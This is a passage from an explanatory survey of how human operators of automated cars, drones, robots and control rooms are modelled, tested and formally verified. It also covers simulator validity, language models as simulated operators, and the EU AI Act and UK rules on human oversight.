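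Some studies skip fitting. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) tested a language model that instructs a driver and brakes if necessary. The simulated driver follows a fixed script and acts half a second after perceiving something, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres. Real drivers of manual cars take about one second to respond to sudden events, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), so a car at the same speed would travel 10 metres. The script was adequate for the study's purpose of showing that identical inputs always produce identical behaviour, but it cannot show whether the coach would make a real driver safer.

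### Separating what people want from how they err

Suppose a log shows that a water-plant operator dismisses 73% of a certain type of alarm without checking. In the noisily rational model from the section on shared control,

**probability of dismissing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))**

where d is how much more the operator values dismissing the alarm than checking it, and β is how reliably the operator picks the option they value more. The log determines only the product β × d, which must equal 1. Very different operators fit it equally well, but they would respond differently if the plant made dismissing an alarm one unit less attractive, for instance by demanding a written reason:

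| Explanation | d | β | Dismissals now | Dismissals after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers to save time and chooses consistently | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Strongly prefers to save time but chooses erratically | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Wants to check but tends to do the opposite | −1 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| Has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | None | 73% | 73% |

A longer log would only make the 73% more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we could not infer from that alone what they want, because any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions.

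Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The habit explanation is about as simple as possible, because it does little more than restate the behaviour. The mirror image of the operator who wants to check but does the opposite is an operator with d = 1 and β = 1 who wants to dismiss alarms and mostly does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such mirror images are about equally complex. They also argue, less formally, that any realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex than explanations like habit, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer.

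They conclude that the analyst must add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people want or how rationally they act that do not come from the observations. Some of these are easy to defend in engineering. A designer can safely assume that drivers do not want to hit obstacles, and one study summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) used that assumption to estimate people's driving expertise. It is harder to say how much delay an operator would accept to avoid a small risk. Wrong assumptions about how people err can also distort the inferred preferences. The same paper cites a proof that, in some continuous control problems, tiny errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in those preferences.

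Another remedy is to observe people when their goal is known. Suppose a drill awards one point for checking an alarm and none for dismissing it, and the operator checks 88% of the time. That gives a β of about 2. If β is the same on shift, the first row of the table is right, and the operator slightly prefers to save time. But the operator may be much less consistent at four in the morning than in a drill. Schwarzer and colleagues train software to infer goals from examples of behaviour with known goals, without modelling how people err. Their method worked well even with very poor demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, but it also requires people to behave the same way when the software is in use as they did in the training examples.

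Extra measurements can narrow the possibilities further. An eye tracker can show whether the operator looked at the alarm, and a supervisor can ask why the operator dismissed it. The operator may have had a good reason. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use nearly the same formula as the noisily rational model, but assume that people always choose what they judge best and seem random only because the analyst lacks some of their information. The water-plant operator, for example, may have just heard from a colleague that the pump was under test. An analyst who treats all unexplained variation as error would then overestimate the operator's error rate.

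### Tests for a fitted model

A model should first predict the behavior of people whose data researchers did not use to fit it. Sun and colleagues' takeover experiment recorded 41 drivers 32 times each. If researchers split such data at random, nearly every driver would appear in both the fitting and the test data, so a model could score well by learning individual habits. Splitting by driver avoids this, but it would not show how the model performs on people very different from these participants, who averaged only 3.6 years of driving experience.

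The distribution of predicted takeover times matters as well as the average. A simple check is to count how many new takeover times exceed the model's 95th percentile. About 10 out of 200 should exceed it. If 25 do, the model underestimates how often people are slow, even if its average is correct.

Rare conditions need a separate test, because a model fitted mostly to clear days can have an excellent overall score and still predict operators' behavior badly in fog. Researchers can leave out every night drive or every alarm flood when fitting the model, then check whether it predicts what operators did in them. A poor result is a reason not to rely on the model in conditions nobody has measured.

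The most demanding test is a change to the system. In the alarm example, all four explanations pass every test on the existing plant, yet their predictions for the redesigned one range from 27% to 88%. Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of a new tax. Rawat and Rust cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models of people's preferences and beliefs are better for predicting the effects of such changes than summaries of past behaviour. Habits formed under the old rules may change when the rules do, even if preferences stay the same. Estimating preferences doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the analyst may have chosen the wrong explanation. Engineers should therefore record the model's prediction before a new display or control goes into service, and measure how operators use it afterwards.

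### Simulators and real roads

Most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) notes that 96% of the 129 studies in a large meta-analysis of takeover times used one. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as the real world, and relative validity if it gives effects of the right direction or relative size.

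Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 people driving a Tesla on English motorways. Each participant was repeatedly asked to take back control, without time pressure.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The simulator was not absolutely valid, since people on the road were about a third faster. The researchers argue for relative validity because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97, but they sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Sorting makes almost any two similarly shaped lists correlate strongly, so the correlation shows that both distributions had long tails. It does not show that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road, and the two groups were different people.

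The groups also differed in ways that could explain the gap. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had extra training, and a safety driver sat beside them. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the driving environment and suggest that a greater sense of risk on the road may explain part of it. However, the experiment cannot separate these causes.

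Other features of simulator studies could make people respond faster than they would in real driving. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that takeovers were more frequent in its experiments than they would be on the road, and that some participants could roughly predict when the next would come. De Winter and colleagues found that participants in such studies drove for 51 minutes on average, which leaves little time to become drowsy.

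The difference between drivers' behaviour in a simulator and on the road also depends on what is measured. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* tested people in both settings. After a placebo, they wandered within their lane by almost the same amount, about 20 centimetres. When following another car, they reacted to its speed changes after 2.29 seconds in the simulator and 2.75 seconds on the road, and exaggerated those changes by 1% in the simulator and 22% on the road. The faster reactions in the simulator are the opposite of what Eriksson and colleagues found for takeovers. An engineer who checked only lane-keeping would have trusted the simulator and fitted too short a reaction delay.

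Agreement between simulators does not show that either one predicts performance on the road. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers performed similarly in two simulators, but their simulator errors had little relation to their errors on the road. Simulators are most useful for comparing designs and for studying hazards that would be unethical to create in traffic. A failure probability estimated in a simulator needs to be checked against real operation before anyone relies on it.

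de Winter and colleagues also question whether the standard experiment represents a real problem. In 93% of the takeover times in the meta-analysis, drivers received a request to take over, typically about seven seconds before a hazard. At 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise the hazard 233 metres away, and a car that could do so reliably should be able to brake by itself. In tests of real automated cars, by contrast, people started about three quarters of 159,840 disengagements without waiting for the car to ask. The critics were themselves enthusiastic takeover researchers. They accept that drivers will sometimes have to take over, and recommend more work on silent failures.

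### People change after the measurement

An operator model that was accurate when fitted can become inaccurate as the operator gains experience. Practice makes some responses faster. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people took over more quickly across repeated rides. Familiarity can also reduce attention, as it probably did for the Uber operator in Tempe. Models fitted earlier might therefore overestimate both how long the operator takes to react and how closely they monitor the system.

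Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams but had a hidden human driver. The assessors were free to look away from the road, but generally kept monitoring it and stayed ready to act. This is weak evidence that drivers of Level 3 cars will be more careful than the rules require, because the assessors were experts on short rides and had to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably helped to keep them attentive. Owners who use such a system every day may behave quite differently.

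Automation can also affect driving after it switches off. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, summarises simulator studies in which drivers responded later and swerved more aggressively after a period of automation. Longer periods seemed to make this worse. The team began a test-track study because nobody knew how far these results applied to real driving. Work cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that, on real roads, drivers' attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to its normal manual-driving level. A model fitted to continuous manual driving would miss that period.

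Monitoring also changes behaviour, sometimes in unintended ways. Some Tesla owners clipped a weight called the Autopilot Buddy to the steering wheel to silence the car's reminders to hold the wheel, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered the seller to stop. The weight made these cars record hands on the wheel even when there were none. Companies can deal with such changes by releasing a system in stages, comparing operators' behaviour with the model's predictions at each stage, and refitting the model when the two diverge.

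### Language models as simulated operators

A language model can read a description of a control room and choose an action, so engineers could use thousands of copies as cheap simulated operators. Evidence is mixed on whether these choices resemble people's. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models did in nearly every experiment. This is a strong result on the first test above, although the tasks were laboratory exercises, not emergencies.

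Models without such training have done worse. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025), Gao and colleagues used a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 units of money and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 units for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. The causes varied, and included the language of the prompt and the role the researchers gave the model. This result is the more worrying one for safety, because accidents depend on unusual choices.

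Both studies used models that are now outdated. More capable models may imitate people better when asked to, but capability alone can make a model a worse stand-in for a human operator. A model that processes all forty alarms at once and does not tire will not make an exhausted operator's mistakes. Its training data may also include accounts of the accident that the engineers are simulating. Running one model a thousand times is also not equivalent to sampling a thousand different people.

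Simulated operators can help engineers find confusing instructions or plausible mistakes before recruiting participants. To estimate error probabilities with a language model, engineers would have to test it with the same screens, faults and time limits as real operators, and show that it acts as often and as late as those operators do, not just that it can explain its choices convincingly.

### The objection from resilience engineering

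Supporters of resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, argue that error models focus on the wrong thing. Procedures never cover every situation, so operators keep systems safe by constantly adjusting what they do. Most of these adjustments work and don't appear in accident statistics. The same habits that usually prevent trouble occasionally contribute to an accident, and investigators then call them errors. On this view, a model that lists ways to fail represents the operator as a faulty component and leaves out most of what the operator contributes.

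The human-initiated disengagements support part of this argument. Test drivers intervened roughly 120,000 times before the car prompted them to, and an analyst who counted only the drivers' failures would miss all of these interventions. Suppose automation alone would cause 100 accidents a year, and an operator prevents 95 of them but causes two by intervening needlessly. The operator's mistakes contributed to all seven remaining accidents, so removing the operator would look sensible, but it would raise the number of accidents to 100 a year.

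Modellers can reply that their formulas already allow for this. An operator's probability of failure is 1 minus their probability of success, and a good model can include recoveries as well as mistakes. To credit operators with the 95 prevented accidents, analysts need a model to estimate what would have happened without them. Not all of the 120,000 interventions prevented a crash. Adapting can also be unsafe, as when the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched the stabiliser's power back on.

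The disagreement is hardest to resolve for events that nobody has foreseen. Modellers cannot assign a meaningful probability to an improvised solution if they have not imagined the problem. Resilience engineers can describe what helps people improvise, such as spare time, varied experience and the authority to stop work, but a regulator cannot use that description to estimate how often improvisation will succeed. A safety case can use both approaches by calculating the probability of failure for known demands and preserving the operator's means of handling unknown ones. The critique is strongest against companies that use a calculated error rate as their only reason for cutting staff.

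### Privacy

Building better operator models requires more data about individual people, often collected over months, because slow responses and lapses are rare. Cameras that follow a driver's gaze also record passengers and, if they capture sound, conversations. Heart-rate data collected to predict a takeover could reveal an illness. An employer could use the same recordings to discipline staff, and employees may not feel free to refuse monitoring. Fear of punishment can also distort the data, since operators may hide mistakes or act differently on camera.

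Companies can reduce the intrusion by collecting less. Amazu and colleagues predicted control-room errors from alarm and screen logs instead of eye trackers and brain recordings, though such logs still show what each person did. ADAS-TO's front cameras protect the driver's privacy but don't show where the driver looked. A car could analyse video on board and keep only a summary, such as the share of time the driver looked away. Researchers would then have no video to check the labels against, whereas Wang and Zhou could check the labels for some of the ADAS-TO clips this way.

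Bazilinskyy and colleagues transcribed their recordings on a researcher's own laptop and removed identifying details by hand before sending the text to a language model for analysis. Removing details by hand is manageable for eight participants but not for thousands of operators. A company with that many operators could let an independent group hold the raw recordings and give managers only the fitted model. Researchers could then check the data, but managers could not look up which operators were tired on a given day.

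## Verifying operator and machine as one system

Even an accurate model of the operator does not show that the operator and the machine are safe together, because each reacts to the other and a dangerous sequence of reactions may be too unusual for anyone to think of testing. Model checking searches for such sequences. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and possible moves between them, then specify a property, such as "the tank never overflows". A program called a model checker examines every state the system can reach. It either proves that the property holds in the model or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step path to a violation.

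When a person is part of the system, the checker combines the operator's states with the machine's. One combined state might be "the driver believes cruise control is on, but it is off". This mismatch is an example of mode confusion, and the checker can search for every path that leads to it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes a proposal to build an operator's mental model from questionnaires and refine it until it is the smallest one that is still safe. Trainers would then know the minimum an operator has to understand. But it is still hard to find out accurately what a person believes about a machine.

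Engineers can read a controller's software to see what it will do next, but they have to make assumptions about what the operator will do. When they find a counterexample, they have to change the machine, the display, the procedure or the training, because they cannot edit the operator's behavior directly as they can edit software.

### Three assumptions about the operator

| Assumption | What a successful check proves | Where it fails |
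|---|---|---|
| The operator follows the procedure | The design is safe if the operator makes no mistakes | Operators make mistakes |
| The operator may do anything | The machine is safe whatever the operator does | Often no useful machine can pass |
| The operator behaves as a fitted probabilistic model | Accidents are rarer than a stated limit, if the model is right | A wrong model gives a precise but wrong answer |

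Assuming a perfect operator is useful for an initial test, because a design that fails even under that assumption needs to change. Passing the test is not enough to show that the design is safe with real operators, as Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond to MCAS showed.

The second gives the strongest guarantee. It suits machines that can protect themselves, such as a robot whose safety filter limits every command. But a car that can only warn its driver will always fail verification, because the checker will find the case in which the driver ignores every warning.

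Some researchers include operator mistakes in their models but limit the number. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2017) models a person working beside a robot. The worker can repeat or omit an action, do it too early or too late, do it in the wrong place or do it badly, up to a fixed number of errors. The researchers did not assign probabilities to these errors, partly because they had no realistic data. They wanted a protective measure, such as slowing the robot when the worker is near, for every hazard that safety engineers considered relevant, however unlikely. This method can reveal hazards that a check of the correct procedure would miss, but it cannot show which hazards are most likely or what happens if the worker exceeds the error limit.

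### A two-state example

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of assumption. Suppose an operator is either attentive or inattentive. In each step of, say, one second, an attentive operator becomes inattentive with probability 0.1, and an inattentive one recovers with probability 0.3. Over a long period, lapses and recoveries balance:

**share of time attentive × 0.1 = share of time inattentive × 0.3**

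The operator is therefore inattentive a quarter of the time.

A hazard now appears, and the operator must notice it within two steps. An attentive operator notices at once, while an inattentive one has two chances to recover. A checker can calculate the risk of a miss by working backwards from the deadline. With one step left, an inattentive operator misses the hazard with probability 0.7. With two steps left, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. There is a 25% chance that the operator is inattentive when the hazard appears, so the probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.49, or about 12%.

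Suppose an alert sounds when the hazard appears and raises the chance of recovery to 0.8 per step. The probability of failure falls to 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%. If the true chance of recovery is only 0.6, it is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4%. The three assumptions lead to very different conclusions:

| Assumption | Failure without the alert | Failure with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the procedure and always watches | 0% | 0% |
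| Operator may do anything, including never looking up | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted model, recovery of 0.8 with the alert | 12% | 1% |
| Fitted model, recovery of 0.6 with the alert | 12% | 4% |

An engineer needs the fitted model to judge whether the alert is worth installing. But an engineer who used 0.8 when the true value was 0.6 would predict only a quarter as many failures as actually occur, and the checker would not detect the mistake. The example also assumes that the machine detects the hazard. In a silent failure, the alert never sounds and the probability of failure stays at 12%.

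### Early work on building controllers around people

A program can also construct a controller that satisfies a property, instead of checking a controller that engineers have already written. This is called synthesis, and researchers often treat it as a game between the controller and everything outside its control, including the operator. A winning strategy for the controller keeps the system safe whatever permitted moves the other player makes.

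In 2014, Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, used this approach for cars that mostly drive themselves. Their controller had to meet four requirements:

- decide whether it needs the driver using only present and past information;
- call the driver only when necessary;
- call at least T steps before a possible failure;
- keep the car safe until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

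In one example, a car had to keep another car in view. A third car could block both its view and its path within two steps, so the controller had to call the driver before that happened. The method did not restrict what the driver did after taking over, so its guarantee ended at the takeover. It also represented the driver's response time by a single number, T, so the guarantee does not cover drivers who take longer than T to respond.

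In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) modelled an operator who gets tired. A simulated drone flew around a road network while the operator steered its camera, and it circled again whenever a picture was poor. The operator took a good picture 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload, with both levels equally likely. After ten pictures, fatigue multiplied these rates by 0.7, so the average fell from 85% to about 60%.

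The researchers modeled the operator and drone together as a Markov decision process and used a program to find the best flight plans for that operator. On one mission, the fastest plan took about 400 units of time and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones entirely took at least 1,040 units. The operator's habits in choosing roads seemed to affect this trade-off more than accuracy or fatigue did. The researchers had no data from real operators and invented the probabilities to match general trends in earlier studies, so their results demonstrate the method but do not measure the effect of fatigue.

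Feng and colleagues also modeled the mission as a game in which the operator could choose any road. In the worst case, the operator could send the drone round the same loop forever, so no plan could guarantee finishing the mission. They therefore assumed that, with a fixed probability, the operator lets the drone choose the road. This assumption rules out the endless loop, and an engineer could estimate that one probability from training records more easily than a full pattern of route choices.

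In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues later considered an attacker who feeds a drone false position data while an operator occasionally checks where it really is. They also ran experiments with people to study how operators make these checks.

Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, modelled a driver who could be attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Their controller could use two alerts and slow the car. A search program generated possible controllers, and a model checker calculated the risk, annoyance and progress each would produce over four hours of driving. The model requires data on how quickly drivers become inattentive under every combination of alerts and speed, but the researchers found little in earlier experiments.

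### Learning an automaton from a simulated driver

The drone operator's mistakes came from probabilities the researchers supplied, whereas a cognitive model generates mistakes itself. Wang and Pinto see this as an advantage over task models, which describe only a person's visible actions and need mistakes added by hand. But cognitive models are more complex and so harder to verify.

Researchers often build these models in a cognitive architecture, a general program for simulating human thought. One such architecture is ACT-R, which produced the simulated operators in the robot-swarm study in the opening section. It works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, it takes in what the simulated person perceives, selects one if-then rule and carries out the resulting mental or physical action. Researchers have translated parts of ACT-R into forms that a model checker can process, but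 current synthesis programs do not appear able to handle a full ACT-R model.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, therefore learned a much smaller model from ACT-R's behaviour. Their simulated driver followed another car in a single lane and adjusted the acceleration according to the headway, which is the gap divided by the driver's own speed:

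**change in acceleration = k₁ × change in headway + k₂ × (headway − preferred headway) × length of the step**

At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the headway is 1.5 seconds. If the driver prefers two seconds, the second term is negative and the driver eases off. The researchers then went through these steps:

1. **Ask questions.** A learning algorithm called L* gave the simulated driver chosen sequences of headways, sorted into four levels. It recorded the acceleration and the if-then rules that produced it.
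2. **Build an automaton.** An automaton is a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences left the driver reacting identically to all further inputs tried, the algorithm treated them as the same state. It found 13 states. Each has one transition for each of the four headway levels, which makes 52 transitions.
3. **Look for disagreements.** The program compared the automaton with the simulated driver on random sequences and corrected any differences it found.
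4. **Solve the game.** The researchers combined the automaton with models of the two cars, sensor errors and a controller. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, then looked for a strategy that would always keep the driver's car behind the one in front until it reached its destination.

UPPAAL found such a strategy. The controller accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no hazard. If the headway or time to collision falls below a warning threshold, it prompts the driver to look again. Below a lower threshold, it brakes. In one recorded moment, the driver chose to speed up when 14 metres behind the other car, but the controller slowed the driver's car.

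The researchers had designed the three responses, so the game showed that there was a safe way to use them. The method can also show when a controller has too few powers. If the controller can only warn the driver and no winning strategy exists, designers can let it brake and solve the game again, or refine the driver model in case its coarseness caused the failure.

The guarantee applies only to the 13-state automaton, not to people. Because the automaton is deterministic, the same sequence of headways always produces the same reaction. Real drivers vary from day to day and from one another, so a strategy that works against every move the automaton permits has been checked against very little human variation. Random testing can also miss a rare reaction that may cause a crash. The researchers suggest learning automata with probabilities or several possible reactions to capture more of this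 variation.

They also set the timing by hand, using ACT-R's cycle and its reaction delays. Their method includes a refinement loop, which runs the new controller with the full ACT-R driver and feeds any violation back into the learning step. They had not yet applied this loop, and no human driver has tested the controller. The study shows that the steps can work together on a simple task, but it provides no evidence that the controller would make a real car safer.

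Some details of the model also need explaining. The property to be proved compares the positions of the two cars, which rules out a collision only if "position" means the front bumper of one car and the rear bumper of the other. At the three moments labeled "Safe, no action" in the published trace, the controller should have left the driver's chosen acceleration unchanged, but at two of them the car's acceleration differs from that choice. The trace may record the two values at different times, but the paper does not explain the difference.

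### Too many states

Hajnorouzi and colleagues needed a small automaton because each variable multiplies the number of combined states, a problem known as state explosion. For example, an operator with three levels of attention, ten levels of fatigue and four possible beliefs about a delivery robot has 120 possible states. If the robot has 1,000 states, there are 120,000 combinations. With two robots there are 120 million, and with three there are 120 billion. Feng and colleagues' model had around 60,000 states, and their software could handle up to about ten billion, enough for two of these robots but not three.

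In synthesis, the number of possible controllers can grow even faster. The 2021 model of driver attention had only 48 states but allowed about 10¹⁴ different controllers, and adding a third alert would raise that to more than 10³⁸. The search program found good controllers for the 48-state model in under two minutes, but it tried only a tiny fraction of the possible controllers, so the ones it found are not guaranteed to be the best.

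Engineers can reduce the number of states by merging similar ones, as the learned automaton does, but this may remove important detail. If an operator becomes dangerous only at the highest level of fatigue, merging the top five levels will hide the problem. *IDDMBSE* (2026) warns that the simplifications needed for model checking quickly reduce fidelity, and combines model checking with experiments and monitoring during operation.

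Engineers can also use compositional reasoning, which checks each part of a system separately under assumptions about the others. For example, they could prove that a robot is safe if the operator answers within ten seconds, and then check separately how often the operator does so. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) develops such reasoning for models with unknown parameters. Compositional reasoning works well only if engineers can find a simple assumption that captures how the parts affect each other. This can be difficult because an operator's speed in answering one robot may depend on how many others are waiting.

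A third approach, statistical model checking, simulates many random runs and counts the failures. It does not need to visit every state, but it gives an estimate with a margin of error instead of a proof. It also needs many runs when failures are rare. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one run in a million, engineers need about three million runs without a failure.

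### What the controller cannot see

A strategy may depend on whether the driver is paying attention, but a real controller has only indirect evidence of this, such as a camera image or a heart rate. Wang and Pinto note that states such as workload and trust are hard even to define precisely. Hajnorouzi and colleagues say that existing synthesis methods of the kind they use unrealistically assume the controller can observe everything in the game, including the driver's mental state.

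The two-state example shows the cost of this assumption. Suppose designers want fewer needless alerts, so the alert sounds only if a camera judges the operator inattentive when the hazard appears. A designer who treats the camera as perfect will still calculate a 1% probability of failure. But if the camera misses one lapse in ten, the result is

**0.25 × (0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.7²) = 2.1%**

The failures more than double, because an operator whose lapse the camera misses gets no alert and recovers only at the usual rate.

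A better controller would treat the camera's reading as evidence. If the camera also wrongly reports 10% of attentive operators as inattentive, an operator it reports as attentive still has a 3.6% chance of being inattentive. The controller could sound the alert anyway when the hazard is serious enough. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve because the controller has to plan for every possible probability that the operator is inattentive, instead of for two known states.

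Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, found a way to include such errors without solving the full problem. They trained a neural network on driving-simulator data to classify drivers as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and measured how often it confused one class with another. They built these error rates into the model used to design the alerts. They also gave the controller the results of extra checks, such as whether the network was at least 80% confident, to show which readings were more trustworthy.

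The controller had to keep both total risk and annoyance below set limits over a 45-minute trip. None of the controllers designed as if the network were always right met both limits once the researchers accounted for its errors. Controllers whose design included those errors met both limits in the model. This is good evidence that designers should not ignore errors in detecting attention, but it does not show that the alerts work on real drivers, because the effect of each alert was an assumption of the model.

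### Guarantees for a range of operators

Engineers rarely know an operator's parameters exactly, so it is risky to prove safety for a single set of values. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute project described in the opening section aimed to extend verification to systems whose user is "mostly unknown, uncertain, highly variable or poorly modeled". One way to do this is parametric model checking, which keeps the unknown numbers as symbols and produces a formula. For the two-state operator with an alert, the formula is

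**probability of failure = a ÷ (a + r) × (1 − q)²**

where a is the probability of becoming inattentive in a step, r is the usual probability of recovery and q is the probability of recovery with the alert. If a is 0.1 and r is 0.3, keeping failures below 2% requires a q of at least 0.72. Engineers then know what an experiment with real operators has to show.

They can also give the checker ranges for the parameters and ask for the worst result. If a lies between 0.05 and 0.2 and q between 0.6 and 0.8, with r still at 0.3, the probability of failure lies between 0.6% and 6.4%. A design that meets its target at 6.4% meets it for every operator within those ranges.

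The range has to include the true value, but a small experiment may leave it too wide to be useful. Suppose that in 40 of 50 trials of the alert, operators recover within one step. The best estimate of q is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. With a at 0.1, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%, so the engineers have not shown that it is below 2%. If operators recovered within one step in 400 of 500 trials, the upper limit on the probability of failure would fall to about 1.4%.

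Even a precise average can mislead if operators differ. Suppose half of them always recover after one alert, while the other half recover with probability 0.6 per step. The average is still 0.8, but the probability of failure is 2% instead of 1%, because the operators who need a second step are the ones who recover more slowly. The range should therefore cover the differences between operators as well as the uncertainty about their average.

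A range of parameters also cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. The two-state model assumes that an operator who misses the first alert is just as likely to respond to the second, but that operator may be asleep. If the chance of recovery is 0.8 on the first step and 0.1 on the second, the probability of failure is 4.5%, whereas a check that allowed any constant q from 0.6 to 0.8 would give a worst case of 4%.

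One remedy is to check several structures at once. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) models tired drivers in a convoy using cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Published studies did not show how time at the wheel, terrain and other influences combine to affect reaction time, so the model includes several candidate functions and lets the checker use any of them. If the checker finds no violation, the convoy keeps a safe distance under all the candidates. However, it explores only a set number of steps, so it could miss a danger that develops later in the journey. The true effect of fatigue might also differ from every candidate.

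Engineers can keep verifying the system after it enters service. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that they can run some forms of model checking during operation if they lack an adequate model at the design stage. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher suggest updating a driver's transition rates from recorded driving and generating a new controller when those rates change significantly. In the two-state example, a company could log how often operators respond to each alert. If the rate fell below 0.72, the proof would no longer support the 2% target, and the company could slow its vehicles until it found the cause.

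## What laws and standards require of human oversight

Few laws require a company to know how often its operators respond to alerts, although logging this would let the company check whether its safety proof still holds. Most laws regulate who the operator is, what the operator can see and whether the operator is able to intervene. Some older engineering standards also require evidence of how often people succeed.

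### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
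- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The supplier does not have to show how often overseers notice a fault or override the system in time. The article's only numerical requirement is that two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

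Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so making operators aware of it is a weak safeguard. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, if a water company halves its night shift, operators may rely more on the software even though the software hasn't changed.

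Technical standards may eventually specify what counts as good evidence of oversight, since the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official EU standard. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development.

That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also moved machinery, including many robots, to a list of products governed by their own sector's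 laws. Cars and aircraft were already on that list, so Article 14 does not apply directly to most machines that move.

It does apply to infrastructure if the AI is a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this narrowly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the organisation using the AI must also be an officially designated "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

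The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but software that warns a grid control room of an impending outage is not, because it is one of several precautions, the operator decides what to do, and a mistaken warning causes no outage.

This reasoning considers false alarms but not missed ones. Once operators stop checking other sources, the tool is no longer just one precaution among several, and its failure to warn them could mislead them as the silent alarms did in the 2003 blackout. The definition the EU adopted in July 2026, after the draft, may cover such a case because it includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft also states that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk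 class.

### Remote operation of driverless vehicles

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over, from journeys without one. A user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the car has issued a request to take over and the time to respond has passed. The government can license companies to run journeys without a user-in-charge.

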